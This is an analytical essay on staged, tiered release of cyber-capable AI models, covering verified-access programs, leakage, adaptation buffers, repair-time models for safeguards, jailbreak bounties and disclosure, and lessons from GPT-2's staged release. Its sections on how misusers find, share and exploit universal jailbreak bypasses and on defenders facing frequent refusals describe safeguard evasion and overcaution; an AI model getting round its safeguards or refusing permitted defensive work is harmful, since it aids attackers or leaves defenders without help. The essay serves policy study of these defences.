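Anthropic said in May that it would work with partners, including the US and allied governments, to bring more organisations into the project. In June, about two months after the project began, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, so the partners had exclusive access to this level of capability for much less than 168 days. The safeguards blocked most security work, which preserved part of the partners' advantage.

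In October, Anthropic opened a new version of its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocked requests. Members of Glasswing, a project that began with a list of organisations Anthropic chose, moved into a level called Specialized Access.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI used tiers of access from the start, introducing a pilot in February 2026 alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from a thief. OpenAI therefore began verifying users' identities and relaxing safeguards for those it approved. Security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only program.

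In April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate, and that it should admit people by objective checks, automated where possible. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse software without its source code, for users in the highest tiers.

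By May the program had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

| Level | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Anyone | General work, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking that patches work |
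| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small preview group, with stronger verification | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences |

OpenAI illustrated the differences between access levels with a flaw that was already public. The standard model declined to write an exploit for it. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a test server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live site. Trusted Access still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide inside a network, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

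Verified accounts are valuable to thieves, so OpenAI set rules for them. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to use a phishing-resistant login. Members may not share or sell their access, and OpenAI says they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access where it could not see how people were using a model, such as when customers reach it through another company's platform.

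The two programs gave defenders different kinds of advantage. Glasswing's partners had a model, Mythos Preview, that the public did not have, so an attacker who wanted it had to steal access or find a substitute. GPT-5.5 had already been public for two weeks when OpenAI described its three levels, and OpenAI said it had not designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable. The main advantage for defenders in OpenAI's program was that the model refused them less often, and an attacker who bypassed the public model's safeguards would remove most of that advantage.

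OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach for its strongest models. In August 2026, it introduced two tiers in Daybreak, its wider program for defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), the Blue tier offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and the Red tier offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

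In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as having "Critical" cyber capabilities, first to a limited group of Daybreak organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that paying ChatGPT users were annoyed at the wait, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the "messy rollout" and promised them access quickly. A head start of only a few days would be too short for most patches, because Anthropic found that a serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch on average, not counting the time needed to install the fix. Altman's apology also shows a commercial pressure that the game represents only as a fixed cost per week.

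In November, OpenAI offered a version of Astra trained for security work, first to selected customers in the Red tier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this version as better at finding and fixing flaws. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

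These are OpenAI's own results, and accounts differ on how many of the flaws have patches. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI gave maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites one report that the owners had patched everything and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for the Linux flaws. A prepared patch could save volunteers a lot of work, but someone still has to test, accept and install it. According to the same article, the search for Linux flaws cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 found. At that price, a large company can pay for its own search, but most hospitals can't.

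### Reach and leakage

Admitting more defenders protects more systems, but it also gives attackers more ways to get access. An attacker might steal a member's account or bribe an employee. An attacker with no criminal record might also pass the identity check under their own name, since the check doesn't establish what they will do.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* leaves leaks out of its window formula, but they can be counted as another route to a substitute, which raises S. If each member has about a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking access, a figure invented for this example, 50 members add 0.05 to S and 3,000 add 3. The table uses the paper's baseline rates and a one-year window.

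| Members | S including leaks | Chance that a member deploys protection in time | Expected number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 69% | 35 |
| 3,000 | 3.95 | 39% | 1,160 |

The larger program protects far more members in time, although each member is less likely to be protected. The smaller program is better only if each of its members protects more than about 34 times as many people as a member of the larger one. That is plausible for some of Glasswing's partners. A patch from Apple or Microsoft can protect hundreds of millions of people, while a local company's security team protects only the people who depend on that company.

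The example probably exaggerates the harm from leaks from a hosted model, because in it, one leak gives attackers the capability permanently. A developer that notices a stolen account can close it, so faster detection makes it safer to admit more people. If the developer instead gave each member a copy of the weights, a single leak could be permanent.

A developer can also admit the fifty most important defenders first, then thousands more once those fifty have fixed their worst security flaws. Offering different tiers of access at the same time has a similar effect, because a thief can do less with a stolen account from a lower tier. OpenAI's May system did both, with thousands of people eligible for Trusted Access and a much smaller group using GPT-5.5-Cyber.

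### Defenders who are left out

Ee and Kraprayoon observe that Glasswing's first members were mostly large US companies. They contrast these with "trailing-edge organizations" such as hospitals, water and power utilities, and port authorities, which run essential systems but have little money for security and many old machines. Such organisations have survived partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, a protection that cheap AI attacks could remove.

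A hospital outside Glasswing benefits when Microsoft patches the software it uses, but only if it installs the patch. Much of its risk also comes from its own network settings, old equipment and specialised software, which no partner may ever examine. Giving the hospital access to Mythos Preview wouldn't solve this if nobody there had time to use it. Security companies and cloud providers that already serve many hospitals might reach them sooner. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest prioritising providers with this kind of reach. They also suggest starting with sectors where a failure would do the most harm, such as energy and water.

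Some defenders inside the programs also find the models too restricted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into frequent refusals from advanced models. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Loosening those limits would help these researchers but would also make a stolen Blue account more useful to an attacker.

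Verification takes time, which is also a problem in emergencies. During an attack, hosted models refused requests from Hugging Face's response team. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests an emergency mode in which a provider unlocks a model for an identified responder working on a specific case, in an isolated workspace, with logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and a review afterwards. An attacker could abuse this mode by impersonating a responder, so the provider would have to test it against stolen credentials before anyone needed it.

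Money can help with some of these gaps. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to IBTimes Australia. Ee and Kraprayoon think free access alone won't be enough, because these organisations also need people who can use the tools.

### Adaptation buffers and unused time

A defender-first window is one way to use what some researchers call an *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a dangerous capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access during this time to a quarantine. A quarantine slows the spread of a disease so that hospitals can cope and scientists can develop a vaccine, but people stay protected afterward only if they are vaccinated before it ends.

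Their example of a wasted buffer is China's response to COVID-19. Strict controls kept the virus largely out of the country for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines, and too few elderly people had taken them. When the controls ended, a wave of infections killed many people. Similarly, if companies restrict a model while hospitals and utilities stay as vulnerable as before, attacks could arrive later but do just as much damage.

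The comparison with lockdowns is useful but imperfect. A government can decide when to end a lockdown within its borders. An AI developer can extend its restrictions, but defenders lose their head start when a rival releases a comparable model or somebody steals one. Developers therefore have less control over the deadline than health officials did, which makes it more important to start the defensive work at once.

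Ee and Kraprayoon admit that buffers have drawbacks. People wait longer for useful models, outsiders cannot check a company's claims about a model they cannot use, and the organisations with access gain an advantage over everyone else. Defenders need to gain enough from the delay to outweigh these drawbacks.

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise the work, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Governments would pick the most exposed defenders, adapt general models into tools for their systems, and send engineers to help install them. A US health research agency already has a similar project, worth more than $40 million, to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital copies of hospital systems so engineers can test patches without endangering patients.

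They also argue that AI developers should improve the skills that favour defence. Finding flaws is one such skill, but Glasswing suggests it is no longer the slowest step. Tools that write and test patches, list the machines an organisation owns, or sort real alarms from false ones could help more. *The Oracle's Gambit* partly supports this, since the speed of testing and writing patches affected the defender's welfare more than any other ability in its game.

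The recommendation fits the Glasswing figures better than a simple call for longer windows. If maintainers cannot keep up with the reports they already have, another month of exclusive access may mostly produce a longer list of unpatched flaws, which would be dangerous if an attacker stole it. The extra month would be more useful if it came with people to check the reports and write the patches.

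A developer could also end the early-access window when defenders have made enough progress, instead of on a set date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends milestones such as tested patches, coverage of widely used open-source code, and help for organisations that cannot deploy protection themselves. It also recommends that developers record how long recipients take to turn access into protection, because without such records nobody can tell whether early access protected anyone. For a project like Glasswing, the most useful single figure would be the share of vulnerable machines that have installed a patch. Anthropic's counts of flaws found and patches written do not measure this.

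## How adaptive misuse wears a safeguard down

In the monthly comparison of release with waiting, the strength of protection, d, was a fixed number. In practice, people who want to misuse a model react to its safeguards. They look for bypasses, share the ones they find, and hurry to use them before the developer closes them. Some move to a model with weaker safeguards. Protection therefore depends on how well the safeguard works on the day of release, how often people find new bypasses, and how fast the developer closes them.

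Sharing bypasses matters most for opportunistic misusers. Few of them could find a bypass, but anyone can copy one, so a safeguard that stops 95% of them this week may stop almost none next week if somebody publishes a universal bypass. Some groups also teach their members to get past AI safeguards, including the terrorist group Boko Haram, according to reports cited in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

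### The race between discovery and repair

In the earlier example, safeguards stopped 90% of misuse and the release gained 7.8 units a month. Suppose someone finds a new bypass on average 30 days after the last repair, and the developer closes it R days after its first use. This repair time, R, includes any days before the developer notices the bypass. The safeguard is then intact for 30/(30 + R) of the time.

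Suppose also that the safeguard stops no misuse at all while a bypass is open. Legitimate users still gain 9 units a month, but misuse does 12 units of harm, so the release loses 3 a month during that time. The average monthly gain is

(30 × 7.8 − R × 3)/(30 + R).

The last column of the table assumes that misusers rush to use an open bypass, which doubles the harm to 24 units a month.

| Repair time | Share of time the safeguard is intact | Monthly gain | Monthly gain if misuse doubles while a bypass is open |
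|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 days | 75% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 30 days | 50% | 2.4 | −3.6 |
| 60 days | 33% | 0.6 | −7.4 |
| 90 days | 25% | −0.3 | −9.3 |

The release does more harm than good if repairs take longer than 78 days, or longer than about 16 days if misuse doubles while a bypass is open. Every row has the same 90% safeguard, so these releases would all get the same result in a test on launch day.

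Repairing a safeguard faster can help more than strengthening it. With a 30-day repair time, raising the safeguard's strength from 90% to 95% increases the gain only from 2.4 to 2.7, while halving the repair time increases it to 4.2. Doubling the time a new bypass takes to appear, to 60 days, also gives 4.2, because for a given strength the gain depends only on the ratio of that time to the repair time.

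This illustration uses invented numbers and leaves out several important factors. Many bypasses are narrow and leave most of the protection in place, and other layers may also keep working. If account bans and monitoring still stop half of all misuse while a bypass is open, the release gains 3 units a month during that time, so slow repairs can never make releasing worse than waiting.

Undetected bypasses, however, reduce the gain. If the developer repairs nine in ten bypasses in 10 days but takes a year to notice and close the tenth, the average repair time rises from 10 days to 45.5, and the monthly gain falls from 5.1 to 1.3. The average also doesn't account for irreversible damage that someone could do on the first day of a short gap.

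### Turning testers' effort into a risk estimate

The closest published method is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, in which Joshua Clymer and colleagues estimate risk before launch and keep updating the estimate while people use the model. They consider only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

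In this method, a safeguard protects people by costing misusers time. Experts estimate how likely a novice would be to succeed after a given amount of work with an unguarded model. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with such a model. Let E(r) be the extra time, estimated from the testers' results, needed to get those r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success, p, then follows the rule

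p(with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days) = p(without safeguards, after r/Q days).

A novice facing safeguards therefore makes the same progress but takes longer, and some novices give up first. The experts also estimate how long people are willing to keep trying. In the invented example below, 50 novices start each year, and each one who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success.

| | Weeks of work needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
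|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 8 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 12 | 5 | 0.5 |

Releasing the model adds 1.9 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.4 with them. The developer multiplies the added successes by the harm from each one to get the added risk, then compares that risk with its limit. The safeguards prevent most of the added harm in this example because they require four extra weeks of work, which most novices won't do.

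Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for bypasses. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling the main testers when they would have lost an account and adding a time penalty. A second team would measure how long it takes to get a new account, and that time would determine the size of the penalty.

After launch, testers keep searching for bypasses and may look online or buy them on black markets, as a misuser could. The developer in the example retrains its safeguards on new bypasses every 24 hours. It also pays for reports of bypasses and buys them from black markets when their price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimate suggests that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

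Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then tested it in a simulation. Novices begin their attempts on random dates, and on a chosen day a universal bypass makes the safeguards useless. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed an unguarded model allows. With the paper's example inputs, risk passed the limit three months after the bypass appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would have acted in time.

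The delay exists because the misuse that Clymer and colleagues simulated takes a novice weeks or months. The illustration with R assumes that harm starts as soon as a bypass opens, which is closer to the case of a criminal group that already has a target and lacks only an exploit. A 30-day repair time might be fast enough against the novice but far too slow against that group. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem because the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough.

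The paper's result also depends on the assumption that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of answers a day. Someone who collected all the answers on the first day would still have them after the repair. The paper admits that some of its assumptions are false, but argues that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. Values that are too cautious will cause false alarms and lead the developer to restrict the model for no reason. The method also leaves out sophisticated misusers, who may do most of the damage.

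Even with uncertain inputs, the exercise gives a developer a deadline for repairs based on how long the misuse takes, which a launch-day test does not provide.

### What is known about repair times

Outsiders cannot check whether developers meet such deadlines, because companies do not publish regular figures on how long repairs take. In one of the few public cases, a government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and 18 days after the order the company announced a classifier against the technique Amazon had reported. Because of the suspension, nobody could use the technique on the public model during the repair.

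A developer may also believe it has closed a bypass when it hasn't. AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If an unverified fix fails, the bypass stays open longer than the developer's records show.

There is more evidence about discovery, though it mostly measures hours of expert work rather than calendar time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI developed a bypass for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Nobody knows how that translates into the time before a criminal finds a bypass, so the 30 days in the illustration could be much too long or too short.

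### Bounties and disclosure

A developer can shorten repair times by paying outsiders to report bypasses. It can also run a bounty before launch, when an unfixed bypass does no harm. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed.

Bounties after launch also need to give people who find a bypass a reason to report it rather than publish, sell or use it. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training program MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers make reporting too unattractive. They found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report bypasses. For bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's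 agreement covered even bypasses the company had already fixed.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offered less. They either had no program for reporting security flaws or excluded bypasses from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

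Anthropic opened a different channel for reporting cybersecurity bypasses after the suspension of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a bypass without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the channel pays nothing, so it gives people who could sell a bypass on the black market little reason to report it instead.

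Keeping a bypass secret is useful until it is fixed, since publishing it would help misusers. After that, secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation, and it can leave other companies' models exposed if the same bypass works on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose coordinated disclosure, like that used for software flaws. They want an independent clearinghouse to collect reports, notify every affected developer at once and publish how often people find bypasses and how long each developer takes to fix them. In cybersecurity, the CERT Coordination Center has done similar work since 1988. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it has an interest in how this market develops, but the proposed figures would supply the most important data missing from the discovery-and-repair calculation.

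Google disagrees that a reporting program is the right tool, saying that fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. If Google is right, a faster reporting channel would shorten a long repair by only a few days, and developers would get more from designing safeguards that take longer to defeat. Anthropic's 18-day repair suggests that companies can fix at least some narrow bypasses quickly.

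Developers also need to decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic has drafted a scale with levels from 0 to 4, based on four questions: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic can raise the level if no repair is likely soon. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

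Under both companies' bounty programs, the developer rates how serious each reported bypass is, and it benefits from calling a bypass minor. CNAS wants the US government to run a standing process that reproduces each reported bypass, tests it on other companies' models and rates the risk. That would make the ratings more independent, but it would delay the repair if the developer waited for the government's rating.

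### Viral escape and partial immunity

Epidemiologists argued over a similar problem when Britain and Canada delayed second doses of COVID-19 vaccines. The virus could keep multiplying in partly immune people, and some researchers feared this would produce variants that the vaccines could not stop, a process called *immune escape*.

Saad-Roy, Morris and colleagues (2021) explained why partial immunity might be the worst case in *Epidemiological and evolutionary considerations of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dosing regimes*. An escape variant has to arise by mutation and then spread faster than the ordinary virus. Mutations have the most chances to arise in people with little immunity, because the virus multiplies most in them, but the advantage of escaping immunity is greatest in people with strong immunity. In people with intermediate immunity, the virus has some opportunity to mutate and gains some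 advantage from escape.

Saad-Roy and colleagues simulated vaccination policies under several assumptions. In one scenario, each infection in someone whose single-dose immunity had faded contributed 20 times as much to viral adaptation as an infection after two doses. If single-dose immunity was also weak, giving everyone only one dose led to much faster adaptation. Giving a second dose, even late, reduced the problem. If a single dose worked well, wider vaccination usually reduced adaptation because fewer people became infected. The researchers warned that their evolutionary model was the simplest possible and could give only a general indication. Britain and Canada planned to give second doses, so neither was following the most worrying policy in the simulation.

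Cobey, Larremore and colleagues agreed that partial immunity could speed up viral escape but thought it was more likely to slow escape down (*Concerns about SARS-CoV-2 evolution should not hold back efforts to expand vaccination*, 2021). Every infection gives the virus more chances to mutate, so preventing infections also prevents mutations.

Suppose a vaccination campaign that gives full doses to a few people leaves a million infections, while one that gives partial protection to many leaves 400,000, including 100,000 in partly immune people. If an infection in a partly immune person is three times as likely as any other to produce an escape variant, the wider campaign carries the same risk as 600,000 ordinary infections, 40% less than the narrower one. The wider campaign would be riskier only if infections in partly immune people were more than seven times as likely as others to produce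 an escape variant.

The disagreement is therefore about how many infections one dose prevents and how much more dangerous each remaining infection is. Marginal Revolution's *Dose Stretching Policies Probably Reduce Mutation Risk* (2021) reprints Cobey and colleagues' evidence on the second question. An influenza study had found no sign that infections in vaccinated people favoured escape variants. Long infections in people with weak immune systems seemed a likelier source, and vaccination might shorten those. The virus can also evolve to escape the immunity people gain from infection, so leaving people unvaccinated does not remove the pressure towards escape.

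Later research accepts the main mechanism but adds qualifications. *The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation* also predicts that faster vaccination will delay escape mutations. *Pathogen evolution during vaccination campaigns* notes that leaky vaccines weaken the effect because they prevent fewer infections and leave more virus in those who catch the disease. *Waning immunity drives respiratory virus evolution and reinfection* proposes that partly immune people could also help an escape variant spread even if it arose in someone else. Cobey and colleagues have the better argument where partial doses cut transmission substantially, but their case is much weaker otherwise.

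### More users, more searching

Vaccinating more people, even if each is only weakly protected, tends to reduce infections and so the chances for an escape variant to arise. Cobey and colleagues relied on this effect, which a wide AI release lacks. Giving more people access to a safeguarded model increases the number who might look for a bypass. People looking for one also learn from each refusal and change their next attempt, whereas mutations are random.

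Unlike a health service, which has to call people back for another injection, a developer can update a hosted safeguard for all its users at once. It can also ban people who keep testing the limits. Most new users mean no harm, and some will report bypasses they find. So although a larger release can make bypasses more frequent, it can also get them fixed sooner.

The table extends the illustration to larger releases, starting with a repair time of 10 days. The assumption is that benefits, potential harm and the rate at which people find bypasses all grow in proportion to the number of users.

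| Users, compared with the first release | Days until the next bypass | Monthly gain if repairs still take 10 days | Monthly gain if repair time falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 30 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 15 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| 3 times | 10 | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| 5 times | 6 | 5.3 | 25.5 |
| 8 times | 3.75 | −0.4 | 40.8 |

If repairs do not get faster, expanding the release helps at first, but once the release reaches eight times its original size, it does more harm than good. If repair time falls as quickly as the time between bypasses, the safeguard stays intact for the same share of the time, and the gain keeps growing with the number of users.

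Neither column is realistic. Ten times as many users probably won't include ten times as many skilled searchers, because the most determined ones may join at the start. Repairs won't be ten times as fast with ten times as many reports either, since staff have to read the reports and a new classifier takes time to train and test. But the comparison gives a developer a practical reason to hire people to handle reports before it admits more users, and to measure repair times at each step.

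### Hidden safeguards and displaced misuse

A misuser who cannot get past one model's safeguards may try another model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal bypass, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000.

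Those estimates apply only to FAR.AI's tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that somebody had found a universal bypass for GPT-5.6 Sol by August. Even a $14,000 bypass would fit within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, though it would leave only $16,000 for everything else.

FAR.AI concludes that the whole system's safety depends greatly on the weakest accessible frontier model. This holds only for tasks that the weaker model can do about as well as the others.

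Research on car theft suggests that displacement also depends on whether criminals can see the protection. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that police can switch on to find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack's effects in American cities in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998).

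According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, every three LoJacks installed in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. Boston's theft rate fell by half after the system arrived, though other causes may have contributed. LoJack buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Most of it went to other people because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. This required the device in fewer than about 2% of cars.

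The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones had it. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) found that thefts of those cars fell by 55%, but that most of this reduction was offset by more thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models sold without LoJack.

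A refusal resembles the Mexican version, because a misuser learns at once that this model is protected and that another might be better. Monitoring accounts and reviewing conversations later is closer to the American version. A misuser who gets an answer cannot know whether the developer has noticed, and if several companies monitor accounts without revealing how, moving to another model does not remove the risk of being caught. An immediate refusal also helps a misuser refine a bypass, while a ban that comes days later reveals much less about which request caused it.

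Hidden safeguards deter people only if they know that such safeguards exist and lead to consequences, as car thieves in Boston knew about LoJack, a hidden tracking device. A developer could publish how many accounts it closes and refers to the police without explaining how it found them. But if the developer acts only after the model has answered, the misuser keeps the answer. That is unacceptable when one answer could contribute to a catastrophe, so the model still has to refuse the most dangerous requests. Secret safeguards are also harder for outsiders to test, and a legitimate user who loses an account without an explanation has little chance of getting it back.

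## What a limited stage can show, and when it gives false assurance

A small release can work as an experiment in which the developer gives some people access, watches what happens, and uses the results to help decide on wider access. The danger is *false assurance*, a belief in more protection than exists, which leads people to take risks or drop other defences. It can arise when a developer takes a stage without visible problems as proof of safety, when people read more into a test than it measured, or when others become less careful because a company has announced protection.

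### How much a quiet stage rules out

Surgeons face a similar problem when they try a new operation on a few hundred patients and nothing goes wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication may still be possible even if it has not happened yet. They recommended the *rule of three*, a formula from the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has a complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

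The rule can apply to users of an AI model. If each user independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that none of n users does so is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty stages of n users would pass without harm.

Suppose 5,000 people use a model for a month and none of them causes harm. The 95% upper bound on the monthly rate is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which still allows 60,000 cases a month among 100 million users. The developer can't tell from that month alone whether the true number is zero or in the tens of thousands.

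The bound also assumes that the developer would notice every case of harm. If it would notice only a tenth of cases, the bound is ten times higher. In general, if the developer would notice a share s of cases, noticing none among n users is consistent with up to 3N/(n × s) cases among the N users of the next stage. The table shows this bound for a stage of 5,000 users in which the developer noticed no harm.

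| Users in the next stage | Cases allowed if the developer notices all of them | Cases allowed if it notices a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 60 |
| 50,000 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 million | 600 | 6,000 |
| 100 million | 60,000 | 600,000 |

This is a good argument for widening access in small steps. A developer that notices a tenth of cases could face 300 of them when it goes from 5,000 users to 50,000, but it would notice about 30 and could then stop. If it went straight to 100 million users, it would learn the same thing only after many more cases.

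Small stages are good at revealing common problems. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of users, a stage with 300 people has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But small stages are nearly useless for ruling out rare catastrophes. To be 95% confident that fewer than one user in ten million would cause a catastrophe in a given month, a developer would need to see 30 million users go a month without causing one, which is no longer a limited release. This calculation also ignores how severe each case is, though one sophisticated misuser can do more harm than thousands of opportunistic ones.

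### Early users are not typical users

The rule of three holds only if later users resemble the first ones. In a staged release they usually don't, because the developer picks the first users for being trustworthy.

Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public would misuse a model, but only one in 20,000 vetted users would. A stage with 5,000 vetted users would have an expected 0.25 misusers and a 78% chance of having none. If the 5,000 people were instead drawn at random from the public, the expected number would be five, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. A developer who chose vetted users would therefore probably see no misuse, even though a release to 100 million members of the public would include about 100,000 misusers. Adding more vetted users doesn't help much, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the misuse rate among vetted users.

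If vetted users show little sign of misuse during a limited stage, that is still reasonable evidence for admitting more people who pass the same checks. But a sophisticated misuser who passed the checks has a reason to behave well until the model is public and each account gets less attention.

The 2021 Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. The neutral board it proposes might reveal more uses, but these would probably be unexpected legitimate uses more often than misuse, because the board would not knowingly give criminals access.

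A stage can also be too short. In the earlier example of novices attempting large-scale harm, each needed 12 weeks of work with a safeguarded model. A one-month stage would end before any of them succeeded, no matter how many had started.

### The GPT-2 release of 2019

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 was an early test of staging. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails, or automate abusive posts on social media, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and how credible people found its writing in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

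| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Samples from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

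Four outside partners studied GPT-2 between releases. Researchers at Cornell found that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the second largest, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish it. People who noticed errors in the text often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well programs could detect the model's text after it had been trained further.

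Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, looking for people planning to misuse the model. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding and no sign of writing code. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and released the largest version.

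### What the GPT-2 stages could show

During the nine months, researchers gathered useful evidence about the model itself, including how convincing its text was, how much more convincing the text became as the model grew, and how reliably software could detect it. Much of this evidence came from partners who studied the largest version before its release, so OpenAI could have obtained it without publishing the smaller versions.

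The evidence about misuse was much weaker. Anyone could download the published versions and run them privately, so OpenAI didn't know how many people were using them or what share of misuse it would notice. Without both numbers, the rule of three gives no bound. Watching forums catches only people who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups were hard to observe and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. They concluded that staging would mainly affect misusers with low or moderate skill.

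It is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. In August, OpenAI said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse. It estimated that a practical detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November its detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which OpenAI said was not enough for use on its own. OpenAI still released that version, although the Middlebury researchers had also shown that extremists could adapt the model.

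That may have been the right decision. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, so further delay would probably have achieved little. But a developer that doesn't specify what results would make it stop can describe almost any result as reassuring.

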